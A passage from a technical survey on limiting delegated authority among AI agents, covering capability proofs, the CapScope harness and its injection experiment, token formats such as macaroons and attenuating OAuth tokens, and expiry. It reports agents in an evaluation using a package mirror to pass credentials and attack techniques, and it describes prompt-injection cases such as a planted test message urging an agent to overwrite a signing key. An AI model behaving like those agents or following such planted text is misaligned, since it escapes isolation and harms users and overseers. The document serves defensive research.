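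The depth falls by at least one with each delegation, so $d_n \le d_0 - n$. Since the depth can't go below zero, no chain contains more than $d_0$ delegations. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives a similar induction for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load and that can call one another.

The proof is short because its assumptions do most of the work:

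- Only a trusted party can mint the capability at the start of a chain.
- No agent can forge a capability or alter one that exists.
- The harness compares parent and child correctly at every delegation.
- Every action passes through a check against the capabilities of the agent that requests it.

The proof also covers only one capability at a time, so it doesn't limit a total. Budgets still need the subtraction described earlier. *Bounded Agents* gives each resource a damage score and each chain of agents a damage budget. Its corresponding proof works only if everything a parent has already used counts against its sub-agent's budget from the start.

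Even when all four assumptions hold, an overly broad original grant can let attacks succeed. Tran-Truong and colleagues showed this with 45 scripted attacks on office workflows such as summarizing a contract or sorting email. With a tight original grant, their monitor, DelegateGuard, blocked all 45. They acknowledge that any correct implementation would do so, because each attack requested something outside the grant. They then added one unnecessary external address to the original grant and left the monitor unchanged, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded even though every delegation in them still obeyed the rule.

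If a sub-agent needs more than its parent can give, the system has to create a new capability. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires an independent authority to issue it, so that the records don't show it as a delegation from the parent.

### Copying, transferring and setting a ceiling

The rule applies whether or not the parent keeps its own capability. An orchestrator can copy read access to a sub-agent, but it has to transfer a single-use approval or a share of a budget. The proof covers both cases because it doesn't depend on how many agents hold a capability.

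If the orchestrator transfers its write capability for `src/parser.py` to the patcher, the two can't edit the file at the same time. But if the patcher crashes, the capability is lost unless the harness reclaims it. Lending the capability is a reasonable compromise. The orchestrator can't use it while the patcher has it, and the harness returns it when the patcher stops for any reason.

Designers also have to choose who decides how much each delegation narrows authority. In most capability systems, the holder decides. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, argue that the resource's owner should have a say too. They work on dataspaces, where companies share data under contracts that software enforces. In their example, an exporter shares a certificate of origin with a customer's agent. The certificate has three groups of fields: public facts such as the product code, commercial figures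 such as the declared value, and the companies' identities. The customer's agent may read the first two groups for customs clearance.

If only the holder decided what to delegate, the agent could pass the declared value to any sub-agent, because it may read that value itself. Under Lee and Lee's proposal, the exporter also limits sub-agents to public facts, used only for customs clearance, and allows at most one hop. A sub-agent can therefore get access to check the product code, but not to look up the receiving company. This division is sensible because the owner knows which data it will let others pass on, and the holder knows how it plans to split the work.

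The ceiling adds latency because the owner's side must check every action against the agreement. In Lee and Lee's test setup, such a check added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or about one second to a fifty-step plan. They have not evaluated the ceiling itself. They also concede that the ceiling limits what a sub-agent can fetch but not what it can learn, because the main agent can paste the declared value into the sub-agent's instructions.

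PunkGo, the system described in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), lets an agent pass on part of its remaining targets, actions and budget, but only to an agent that already exists. Only a human can create a new agent. This keeps a person aware of how many agents there are, but it would be awkward for a harness that frequently starts sub-agents.

### Six types of delegation

*Overlaying Governance* sorts delegations by the limits they impose:

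| Type | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do |
| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources |
| Conditional | Authority that works only while a condition holds, such as being on the company network |
| Depth-bounded | Authority that can make at most $K$ further hops |
| Temporal | Authority that works only during a set period |
| Group | Authority that takes effect only if several people approve, such as two out of three |

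A single delegation can combine several of these. Full delegation satisfies the scope part of the non-widening rule because the child's scope equals the parent's, but it does not apply least privilege.

A depth limit restricts only the length of a delegation chain, so an orchestrator whose capability has depth 1 can still give it to a hundred sub-agents. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' experiment, raising the permitted depth let no additional attack through, because the longer chains still gave no agent authority beyond the original grant. Depth limits are more useful for keeping a system small enough to supervise than for stopping an agent from exceeding its grant.

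Conditions must be checked when the authority is used, because an agent may receive authority on the company network and try to use it after leaving. Conditions must also accumulate along a delegation chain, so that a sub-agent is subject to all of its parent's conditions and any the parent adds. *Mandato* requires this for every derived mandate.

Group delegation, in which two people together can authorize what neither could authorize alone, does not widen authority if the approvals are only an added condition on a grant from someone who already has the permission. This is the case in *Overlaying Governance*, where a trusted component confirms the approvals before it records the delegation. If a policy instead gives a committee a power that none of its members has, the committee's approval creates new authority, and the proof of non-widening has to start from that approval.

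The paper's own guarantee differs in form from the induction above. Its authorization system stores users, agents and resources as a graph and searches the graph at each request. The main theorem is that an agent may view a resource only if some human may view it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organization. An agent therefore loses access as soon as the human at the start of the chain does.

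However, the theorem compares the agent with a human, not with the agent that delegated to it. Whether authority narrows from one agent to the next depends on the scopes and conditions that the policy's designer writes. The theorem also requires only that some human have access, even if the agent is working for someone else. If Alice and Bob both delegate to the same assistant, it can open a document that only Alice can view while working for Bob, provided that its session covers that part of the organization. The theorem still holds, but the assistant is a confused deputy. Giving each user a separate agent identity would avoid this.

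### CapScope's three rules

CapScope applies a simpler form of the non-widening rule to coding agents. Its capabilities have a class and a scope but no individual expiry or depth, and all of them last for one session. Bouras and colleagues define the system by three rules: Mint, Derive and Invoke. Each agent $i$ has a store $\Sigma_i$ of capabilities that its own tool calls may use, and a ceiling $D_i$ on what it may grant to others. The two sets are the same for every agent except the orchestrator.

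**Mint** creates the ceiling for the whole task. Before any agent reads a file or runs a command, the harness makes a separate model call that includes only the user's request and the names of the project's files and directories. The model predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction, turns it into capabilities and freezes them:

$$D_r = P(I_T),$$

where $r$ is the orchestrator, $I_T$ the trusted input and $P$ the resulting policy. In the repair task, $D_r$ contains the read, write and execute entries of the ceiling described earlier. Text in the project's files can't influence this step, although a malicious file name could, which Bouras and colleagues did not test. A user can approve another capability later, and CapScope treats that approval as a new Mint.

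**Derive** gives a sub-agent its store. The orchestrator's model proposes a set of capabilities $C'$, and the harness keeps those that fit within the ceiling:

$$\Sigma_j = \{\, c' \in C' \mid \exists c \in D_i.\ c' \preceq c \,\}.$$

Here agent $i$ starts agent $j$, and $c' \preceq c$ means that $c'$ has the same class as $c$ and no broader a scope. The orchestrator might request read on `tests/**` and execute for `pytest` when it starts the runner, and read on `project/**` and write on `src/**` when it starts the patcher. All four requests are within the orchestrator's own capabilities. If it also requested write on `deploy/**` for the patcher, the harness would drop that request and start the patcher without it.

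Before filtering, the harness adds permissions that the sub-agent's role normally requires, in case the model omitted them. The sub-agent can therefore receive more permissions than the orchestrator requested, but never more than the ceiling allows.

**Invoke** checks each tool call. The harness executes a call only if the calling agent's own store contains a capability that covers it.

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an attack on the runner. An attacker has planted a test file that, when the tests run, prints an official-looking message saying that a signing key has changed and that writing a new key to `src/auth/keys.py` will repair the build. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens. The runner reads the message in the test output and tries to write the file. The runner's store has no write capability, so the harness blocks the write.

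Refusing this write depends on knowing which agent is asking. A single policy for the whole task that refused it would also stop the repair, because the patcher has to write below `src`. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't help either, since editing a source file is ordinary work for a coding agent.

### An orchestrator that grants what it cannot use

CapScope's orchestrator can be read-only. Its store $\Sigma_r$ then contains no write capability, while its ceiling $D_r$ contains write on `src/**`. The orchestrator can give the patcher a write capability that its own tool calls can't use.

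Measured against $\Sigma_r$, this is widening, because the patcher can do something that the orchestrator can't do directly. Measured against $D_r$, it isn't. The design separates the right to use a capability from the right to grant it, much as an office manager may issue laboratory keys without having one. The non-widening rule then applies to the right to grant. Write $A \sqsubseteq B$ if every capability in $A$ is no broader than some capability in $B$. CapScope guarantees

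$$\Sigma_r \sqsubseteq D_r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Sigma_j = D_j \sqsubseteq D_i$$

whenever agent $i$ starts agent $j$. By the same induction as before, every agent's store stays within $D_r$. The guarantee for the task survives, but the more intuitive one, that no sub-agent can do what its parent can't, does not.

The label "read-only" is therefore misleading. The orchestrator has no permission to write, but it has authority to write, because it can start a patcher and tell it what to put in the file. An attacker who controls the orchestrator has to go through the patcher, whose model might refuse, but no check in the harness would stop the write as long as the file is within the ceiling. The separation still protects against an orchestrator that reads a malicious instruction and tries to carry it out itself.

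### The 300-run experiment

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. An orchestrator delegated work to a runner, a patcher and a verifier that reran the tests after each change. All the agents used the model qwen3.5-flash. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in one of five places: the README, the agent instruction file `AGENTS.md`, a skill file, a source comment, or the test output. Each instruction was to do something plausible but unnecessary, such as running a project utility or writing to a project file.

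The four conditions differed only in authorization. In the first, every agent had ambient authority. In the second, one fixed policy blocked familiar dangers such as `sudo`, `curl` and access to `.env` files. In the third, all the agents shared a stricter policy that a model had written for the task before seeing any malicious text. The fourth used CapScope. Three trials of each combination gave 300 runs, or 75 per condition. An attack counted as successful if it left a marker on disk that no legitimate repair would create.

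| Condition | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed policy for all agents | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Task-specific policy for all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary project operations that it didn't forbid. CapScope also outperformed the task-specific policy, which is the most informative comparison because both limit the agents to what the task needs and both completed 68 repairs. Under CapScope, the harness allowed the injected action in three of 75 runs, although the model was no harder to fool and requested the action in 34.

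Separating the runner from the patcher probably explains only a small part of the improvement. Of the 33 successful attacks under the task-specific policy, 25 came through the README, `AGENTS.md` and the skill file, which the orchestrator normally reads. Four came through test output, the route in the signing-key example. Most of the benefit may therefore come from limiting what the orchestrator can do directly, which is also the easier change to make.

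Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the initially predicted ceiling was too narrow and left out a write permission that the patcher needed. In another two, the runner worked out the correct edit but couldn't make it, and the orchestrator never passed the edit to the patcher. The remaining three ended with passing tests but ran out of time, which counted as failure.

The extra time is a stronger objection, since CapScope's mean was more than twice that of ambient authority. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised CapScope's mean above its median of 208 seconds. Agents often tried again after a refusal. Of the 34 runs in which the model requested the injected action, 27 contained repeated attempts. Bouras and colleagues suggest that a person could end such a loop by rejecting the first request, but they turned off human approval for the experiment and did not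 measure this.

All three attacks that succeeded against CapScope came through `AGENTS.md`, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for such cases. Sometimes a sub-agent's grant was wider than its work required, for instance covering a directory when it needed one file. In other cases the malicious text influenced the subtask that the orchestrator wrote, and the sub-agent received the capability the attacker wanted. Both kinds of grant were within the ceiling, so the non-widening rule held throughout but did not prevent the attacks.

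The difference between 33 and 3 is too large to attribute to chance in these runs, but they use only one model and five small bugs, and the 75 runs in each condition repeat just 25 combinations of project and hiding place. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence. The permissions needed for a large refactoring or a change of dependencies would be much harder to predict from file names, so failed repairs and overly wide grants could both become more common.

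### When sub-agents pool their permissions

Suppose an orchestrator has to investigate a bug and answer a question about it on the project's public issue page. Its ceiling includes permission to read `reports/**`, which contains customers' records, and to post comments. It gives the read capability to an investigator and the posting capability to a writer. Both grants are narrower than the ceiling, since the investigator can't post and the writer can't open the reports.

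The writer asks the investigator what causes the bug. The investigator replies with an explanation that quotes a customer's record, and the writer posts the reply. Every tool call was permitted, but together the two agents have published data that neither could have published alone.

Let $f(A)$ be everything that an agent with the permissions $A$ can cause, without help from other agents. With $r$ for reading the reports and $p$ for posting,

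$$f(\{r\}) \cup f(\{p\}) \subsetneq f(\{r, p\}).$$

Publishing a record needs both permissions, so it appears only on the right. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents may reach a forbidden result by combining their abilities, even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs three abilities, one of which depends on the other two, as publishing a record here depends on reading and posting. The paper concludes that checking agents one by one gives no formal guarantee about the whole system.

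That conclusion is correct, but however freely the sub-agents within one task cooperate, they still can't do more than a single agent holding the entire ceiling could, unless they get help from outside the task. Pooling undoes the protection gained by splitting the work but leaves the limit on the task in place. For example, if the orchestrator never received permission to post publicly, its sub-agents couldn't create that permission by communicating with each other.

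Tran-Truong and colleagues' results fit this account. In some of their workflows, a second worker could read what the first wrote to shared memory, so an attacker could try to pass secrets from one to the other. This gave the attacker no new place to send the secrets, because DelegateGuard never gave either worker a destination their parent lacked. Secrets still leaked in a fifth of the attacked runs. All of these leaks were in the code-review workflow, where the task legitimately included posting a public comment.

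The safest remedy is to keep dangerous combinations of permissions out of any one task's ceiling. One task can cover investigating the bug and another writing the public reply, with a person reviewing what passes between them. If one task needs both permissions, the harness can enforce a list of prohibited pairs of actions across the whole session, as *Bounded Agents* proposes. For example, once an agent has read a private report, no agent in that session may post publicly. If every harmful outcome requires at least one listed pair, no sequence of permitted actions can cause harm.

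The protection then depends on the list being complete. On 544 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, the complete list blocked every attack, but 39.9 percent succeeded when one pair was missing. The harness must also check actions one at a time, to avoid the kind of race condition that let Khan's unguarded sub-agents overspend. It tracks only the current session, so it can't stop an agent from reading a report in one session and posting it in the next.

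The check is also blunt, because it depends on the type of action and not on the data involved. In the bug example, it would block both a harmless reply and a leak. With all its checks turned on, the system in *Bounded Agents* reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

When agents from different tasks communicate, their combined authority can exceed each task's ceiling. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation without direct internet access turned a package mirror, a server for installing software, into a message board. Lee and Lee report that the agents used it to exchange credentials and attack techniques. The agents set up the board without exploiting a vulnerability, because the credentials they had received for installing packages were enough.

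## Delegation between machines: signed capability tokens

In CapScope, one harness starts every agent and keeps all their capabilities in its memory. Suppose the patcher in the repair task runs on a cloud provider's machine and the project's files are on a separate file server. The orchestrator then has to send the patcher's write capability over a network, where a type system can't protect it.

The Rust compiler protects a `Cap<Write>` from forgery and a `Budget` from copying only within one program. To send either one elsewhere, the program must turn it into bytes. Any program can produce the same bytes, and compiling the file server checks only its own code, not the sender's. Anything that sees the bytes can also copy them, including the patcher, a logging service, or a model whose input contains them.

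A signed token is a capability written as data and protected by cryptography. Another machine can check that nobody has forged or altered it, but the signature doesn't prevent copying. If a token granted a 20-dollar budget, its holder could present it to two services, and each would allow 20 dollars of spending. To prevent this, some machine still has to keep track of the remaining balance.

### How a macaroon works

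*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued it. The token is intended to replace cookies and similar web credentials, which give full access to whoever has them.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can compute the right tag without the key, and the tag doesn't reveal the key. To issue a macaroon, a service picks an identifier $m_0$ and computes a tag from it with a root key $K$ that only the service knows. Each restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, adds another tag, with the previous tag as the key:

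$$T_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K,\, m_0), \qquad T_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(T_{i-1},\, m_i).$$

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and only the last tag, $T_n$. Here is the paper's example, a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks:

| What the macaroon permits | Its tag | How to compute the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | `90..fc` | HMAC of the identifier, with key $K$ |
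| Chunks 100 to 500 | `f5..30` | HMAC of the chunk caveat, with key `90..fc` |
| Reading chunks 100 to 500 | `0a..9f` | HMAC of the read-only caveat, with key `f5..30` |

An agent with access to chunks 100 to 500 has the tag `f5..30`, so it can compute `0a..9f` on its own and give a sub-agent the read-only version. When the sub-agent makes a request, the service starts from $K$, recomputes all three tags, and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then checks the request against both caveats.

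To remove the read-only caveat, the sub-agent would need `f5..30`, which its macaroon doesn't contain. Finding it from `0a..9f` would mean recovering an HMAC key. If the sub-agent deletes the caveat's text and keeps the tag, the service computes a different tag and refuses the request. Adding a caveat that permits chunks 1 to 1,000 gains the sub-agent nothing, because a request has to satisfy every caveat. A macaroon thus narrows authority by adding conditions, and the service never has to compare two scopes. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines the security that such schemes should provide.

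Caveats can also restrict the circumstances of a request. In another of the paper's examples, a web forum holds a macaroon that lets it read and write chunks 100 to 500 for about a week. The forum gives one user a macaroon for chunk 235 alone, with an earlier expiry time and a caveat that limits requests to one network address. A third-party caveat requires fresh proof from a different service, for example that the user has logged in there or that a virus scanner has approved the file. For agents, an approval service could provide this proof for dangerous actions.

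The main limitation is that only a machine with $K$ can verify a macaroon. A second file server with $K$ could create macaroons as well as check them, as *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposal for agent tokens, points out. The patcher can't tell whether a macaroon it receives is genuine without trying it. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden (2024), an advocate of macaroons, lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

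### Chains of public-key signatures

With public-key signatures, a private key creates signatures and a matching public key can only verify them. A service can therefore publish its public key, and any machine can check the service's tokens without being able to issue them.

SPKI, which appeared as RFC 2693 in 1999, is an early system of this kind. Each SPKI certificate amounts to five values $(I, S, D, A, V)$: the issuer's key, the recipient's key, whether the recipient may delegate, the authorization, and the period of validity. If the first recipient issued the second certificate ($S_1 = I_2$) and had the right to delegate ($D_1$ is true), a verifier can combine two certificates into one:

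$$(I_1, S_1, D_1, A_1, V_1),\ (I_2, S_2, D_2, A_2, V_2)\ \longrightarrow\ (I_1,\ S_2,\ D_2,\ A_1 \cap A_2,\ V_1 \cap V_2).$$

Because the verifier takes the intersection, an agent can sign a certificate for more than it has, but the excess has no effect.

Biscuit, a more recent format, lets holders add restrictions to a token, as macaroons do. The issuer signs the first block, which includes a new public key, and sends the matching private key with the token. To narrow the token, the holder uses that private key to sign another block containing another new public key. The holder passes on the token with only the newest private key, so the recipient can't remove the added block. The restrictions are written in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so every verifier needs a logic engine.

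UCAN, which developers use mainly in decentralized applications, is closer to SPKI. Each token names the recipient's public key, each delegator signs the next token in the chain, and the last recipient signs its own request.

### What a thief can do with a token

A macaroon is a bearer token, so the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. People commonly use Biscuits the same way. This is risky for agents because their tokens may pass through model inputs, tool results and messages between agents, where other software can read them (Niyikiza, 2026, *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*).

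Proof of possession makes a copied token useless on its own. The token names a public key, and the holder has to sign each request with the matching private key, which it never sends. How much this helps depends on what the attacker gets:

| What the attacker gets | With a bearer token | With proof of possession |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Full use until it expires | No use, though the token may reveal what the agent can do |
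| The token and one signed request | Full use until it expires | A repeat of that request, unless the service detects it |
| The token and the holder's private key | Full use until it expires | Full use until it expires |
| Control of what the model asks for | Any call the token permits | Any call the token permits |

The last row matters most for prompt injection. An attacker who controls the model doesn't have to steal anything, because the harness signs the model's requests as usual. For the other rows, the harness has to keep the private key out of the model's input and away from any tool that could read it. If the model can print the key, an attacker can obtain it and make full use of the token.

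A caveat can give a macaroon some of the same protection. A caveat that restricts use to one network address stops a thief at another address, but not another agent on the same machine. Madden describes a caveat that names the holder's key, and a thief can't remove that caveat.

### Recording a delegation and narrowing it

Most web services already use tokens from OAuth, a family of standards in which an authorization server issues access tokens to applications. An OAuth extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) covers delegation. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorization server and asks for another one for the patcher. The server can record the delegation in the new token, which might contain:

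```json
{
  "sub": "developer",
  "scope": "repo:write",
  "act": { "sub": "patcher", "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" } }
}
```

The record shows that the patcher is acting for the developer and that the orchestrator acted before it. But the patcher can still write to the whole repository. The server could have chosen a narrower scope, but the record doesn't require it to. Niyikiza also notes that, under the standard, the nested entries for earlier actors are only informational in access decisions.

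After a bad change to the repository, an investigator can still use the record to find out which agent made the change and for whom. In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) proposes a similar record, with the agent in `act` and the person or system it represents in `sub`. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a verifiable history of each delegation, intended both for audits and for preventing agents from gaining privileges along the way.

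Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), lets a token describe permissions in more detail than a label such as `repo:write`. The token can express a narrow grant by including a structured object that names particular files or a maximum payment. The extension doesn't define how the orchestrator could derive a narrower token itself, or how a file server could check a chain of such tokens.

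### The Attenuating Authorization Tokens draft

Niyikiza's proposal builds on the format of Rich Authorization Requests and adds both missing parts. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth. The latest version is from 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December. Niyikiza intends it to become a standard, but no IETF working group has adopted it, so its details may still change or it may lapse.

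A chain starts with a root token from a trusted issuer. Each holder can then sign a narrower token for the next agent. With shortened keys and hashes, the patcher's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "token-2",
  "iss": "fingerprint of the orchestrator's key",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the patcher's public key" },
  "iat": 1791370800,
  "exp": 1791372600,
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 1,
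  "par_hash": "hash of token-1",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "write_file": {
        "path": { "constraint_type": "one_of",
                  "values": ["src/parser.py", "src/lexer.py"] },
        "text": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`jti` identifies the token, `iss` identifies the signer, and `cnf` contains the key that the patcher must use to sign its requests. `iat` and `exp` are the start and end of a 30-minute lifetime, in seconds since 1970. The two `del_` fields give the token's position in the delegation chain and the highest position allowed. `par_hash` links the token to its parent. The remaining fields list the permitted tools and the constraints on each tool's arguments.

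Niyikiza left the `sub` field out of the token because any delegator could put an arbitrary name there. The chain therefore proves which keys took part, but somebody has to keep a separate record of who controls them. By contrast, the token-exchange example names the parties but leaves the patcher's authority broad.

If a token constrains any argument of a tool, a call to that tool must include every argument the token lists and no others. That is why the example needs an entry for `text`, even though any text is allowed. In the Desktop Commander update described earlier, `execute_command` gained a `shell` argument. A token that constrained only `command` and the timeout would not permit a call with `shell`. The rule doesn't apply if the token lists a tool without any constraints.

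#### How the constraints narrow

The draft defines nine types of constraint. In most cases, the parent's and the child's constraints must be of the same type:

| Type | What it accepts | The child is no broader if |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | One value | It has the same value |
| `range` | Numbers within limits | Its limits are at least as tight |
| `one_of` | Any value on a list | Its list contains only values from the parent's list |
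| `not_one_of` | Any value not on a list | Its list contains everything on the parent's list |
| `contains` | Arrays that include certain elements | It requires all the elements that the parent requires |
| `subset` | Arrays made up only of certain elements | It allows only elements that the parent allows |
| `wildcard` | Anything | The parent is also a wildcard |
| `all` | Values that satisfy every nested constraint | Each of the parent's constraints has its own match in the child that is no broader |
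| `any` | Values that satisfy at least one nested constraint | Each of its constraints is no broader than one of the parent's |

The exceptions are that any constraint can narrow a wildcard, and an `exact` value can narrow a `range` or a `one_of` that accepts it. The enforcement point must reject every other mixture of types, even if the child is clearly narrower. For example, if a parent accepts every server except `production`, a child that accepts only `staging` is invalid because the draft doesn't let `exact` narrow `not_one_of`. This is inconvenient, but two verifiers that follow the rules will always reach the same answer.

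Niyikiza's June version also drops the March version's pattern constraint, which covered path scopes such as `/data/*`. The orchestrator can't express `src/**` with the nine types, so it has to list files one by one. The draft lets others register further types if they supply a comparison that always finishes and never approves a child broader than its parent. Its example type covers everything below a directory and resolves `..`, but it doesn't mention symbolic links, which a file server would have to check separately.

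#### Depth and lifetime

The root token has depth 0, and each derived token is one level deeper than its parent. A holder can lower the maximum depth for its descendants but can't raise it. The remaining depth $d$ in the non-widening rule is `del_max_depth` minus `del_depth`. In the example it is zero, so the patcher can't derive another token, though it can still make calls on another agent's behalf.

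Niyikiza warns against setting the maximum too low, because holders who can't create a narrow token may reuse a broad one. A derived token also can't become valid earlier or expire later than its parent.

#### How the file server checks a request

The file server receives the whole chain, the requested call and the patcher's signed proof of possession. It needs only the root issuer's public key to check them, and it refuses the request if any of these steps fails:

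1. Check that the chain isn't empty.
2. Check that the tokens aren't too large and that no identifier appears twice.
3. Verify the root token's signature with the issuer's public key, then check its depth, times and required fields.
4. Go through each parent and child. The key named in the parent must have signed the child. The child's depth, lifetime, tools and constraints must obey the narrowing rules, and its `par_hash` must match the parent.
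5. Check that the chain's length matches the last token's depth.
6. Check that the last token permits the requested tool and arguments.
7. Verify the proof of possession with the key in the last token. The proof must name that token, the tool and the exact arguments, and it must be recent.
8. Permit the call.

The hash in step 4 prevents an agent from presenting its token with a parent it wasn't derived from. Suppose the orchestrator has two root tokens, A and B, which belong to different tasks but both allow writing to `src/parser.py`, and it derives the patcher's token from A. Without the hash, the patcher could present its token with B, and all the other checks might pass. The patcher wouldn't gain any permissions, but its actions would appear to belong to the wrong task, and it could keep acting after task A was cancelled.

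Step 6 tests the call's arguments against only the last token. If the comparison in step 4 had a bug, a broader token could get through. Since the file server has the whole chain, it could also test the arguments against every token, as a service checks all of a macaroon's caveats. The result would be the same for valid chains, but the extra test would catch a call that the root token never allowed.

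A precaution of this kind seems worthwhile, because Niyikiza describes the comparison of constraints as the new part of the design and its formal verification is still in progress. A search through cases with up to eight constraints and eight values found no counterexamples. Niyikiza also excludes several threats, including an issuer that grants too much and an agent that makes harmful calls within its constraints. The tokens don't limit the order or number of calls, so they can't enforce a total budget.

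#### An objection from the macaroon side

When Niyikiza announced the June version, Madden (2026) asked on the OAuth mailing list why agents shouldn't simply use macaroons. He pointed out that adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the previous tag, so the recipient can't undo the restriction. In Niyikiza's scheme, the patcher has to present the whole chain, so it receives its parent's full token, which stays valid. What stops the patcher from using that token instead of its own?

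Niyikiza (2026) replied that the patcher would have to sign with the orchestrator's private key. The parent token stays valid so that an orchestrator can create several tokens for different sub-agents and keep its own. Public-key signatures also let machines in other organizations verify the chain without sharing a secret. Niyikiza conceded that the scheme lacks the property Madden described and promised to add the comparison to the draft.

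The reply works only if each agent has its own key, which Niyikiza assumes. This assumption could easily fail in practice. If a harness runs the orchestrator and its sub-agents in one process and signs everything with one key, a sub-agent that can choose which chain the harness presents can use the orchestrator's token. A macaroon doesn't carry this risk if the sub-agent receives only the narrowed version.

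### Narrowing offline or through a central server

An orchestrator using token exchange has to contact the authorization server for every delegation, but with macaroons or Niyikiza's tokens it can create a sub-agent's token locally, even if the server is down or belongs to another organization.

Speed is the less convincing reason to avoid the central server. A delay like the 20 milliseconds that Lee and Lee measured would rarely be noticeable, because a model often takes seconds to generate a call. Delay could matter when an agent starts hundreds of sub-agents at once, or when the server is far away or overloaded.

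Offline tokens add computation and data to each request. Birgisson and colleagues chose HMAC partly because even an old browser on slow hardware can compute it, and a macaroon has only one tag however many caveats it contains. Niyikiza's chains take more computation and space. A root token with three derived tokens requires five signature checks, one for each token and one for the proof of possession. Niyikiza estimates that a single token is 1 to 4 kilobytes. Chains of two or more will often exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that common web proxies allow for headers, so Niyikiza recommends sending them in the request body. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, the company behind the reference implementation, so these are a vendor's figures. The draft gives no timings.

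The stronger argument for offline tokens is that they let companies delegate work without depending on each other's authorization servers. If a customer's agent delegates to a supplier's agent, neither company may want the other's server involved in every step. If it were, an outage at one company would stop the work of both.

In exchange, the issuer loses control and visibility. A central server handles every delegation as it happens, so it can refuse one that looks suspicious or violates a new policy, and it can immediately stop issuing tokens to a compromised agent. The issuer of an offline token has no record of which further tokens exist, and Niyikiza leaves cancelling individual tokens to future work. The file server receives the full chain whenever an agent uses it, so it can log every delegation that leads to an action, but nobody learns about the others.

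*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another Internet-Draft, emphasizes control more. It combines existing OAuth mechanisms so that cancelling a grant also cancels everything that depends on it in real time, and it keeps a tamper-evident audit trail. The two approaches can work together. For the repair task, the orchestrator could narrow read and write access offline, since mistakes there are easy to undo. A deployment could require fresh approval from a central service, enforced by a third-party caveat. The service would then be involved only in the few actions that a person would want the chance to refuse at the last moment.

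## Expiry, revocation and single use

An issuer that lets agents narrow tokens offline has no record of which tokens exist, so it can't easily cancel one. Issuers usually set an expiry time as a precaution. Authority can also end when a block of code finishes, or when the holder has used it a set number of times. Of these three limits, a compiler can check only the end of a block.

In TACIT, file access ends with the block that requested it, but that block might run for a minute or a week. The compiler runs before the program starts, so it can't determine when a given line will execute. A programmer could write a function that checks a token's expiry time and returns a `Fresh<Token>`, and then require that type for every write. But the type would show only that the program had checked the time at some point. If the program then waited ten minutes for a model's answer, the value would still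 be a `Fresh<Token>`, even if the token had expired.

Ordinary types can't count uses across runs. A restarted program or a second machine can load the same affine approval again, so the count has to be in a record that survives crashes and that every machine checks.

### Expiry times and clocks

Along a delegation chain, a capability expires at the earliest time that any link allows:

$$t_{\text{effective}} = \min(t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n).$$

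If the orchestrator's write capability expires at 15:00 and the patcher's token has an expiry of 15:30, the patcher still loses access at 15:00. A harness can refuse to create such a token or set its expiry to 15:00.

The comparison has to use expiry times rather than durations. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a child capability's time-to-live (how long it lasts before the system removes it) to be no longer than its parent's. If each period starts when the system creates the capability, a child can satisfy this rule and still outlast its parent. For example, an orchestrator with a 60-minute capability starting at 14:00 could give the patcher a 60-minute capability at 14:50. The patcher would then keep access until 15:50, although the orchestrator's access ended at 15:00.

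Clocks on different machines also differ. If the file server's clock is two minutes slow, it accepts the patcher's token until 15:02. It also rejects a new token for the first two minutes because the start time seems to be in the future. Administrators often avoid such rejections by allowing a tolerance, but a two-minute tolerance on this server would keep the token working until 15:04. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, requires the ledger that records each action to read the time itself and ignore any time the caller supplies.

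Suppose the authority for a ten-minute deployment expires at 15:00, and the deployment starts at 14:58. The check at the start succeeds, but the deployment finishes at 15:08. Under Schrock's rules, expiry prevents new actions from starting but lets this one finish, and the ledger still records its outcome. The alternative is to check again between steps, which could leave half the servers running the new version and half the old. For actions that are dangerous to interrupt, it seems better to refuse at the start if less time remains than the action normally takes.

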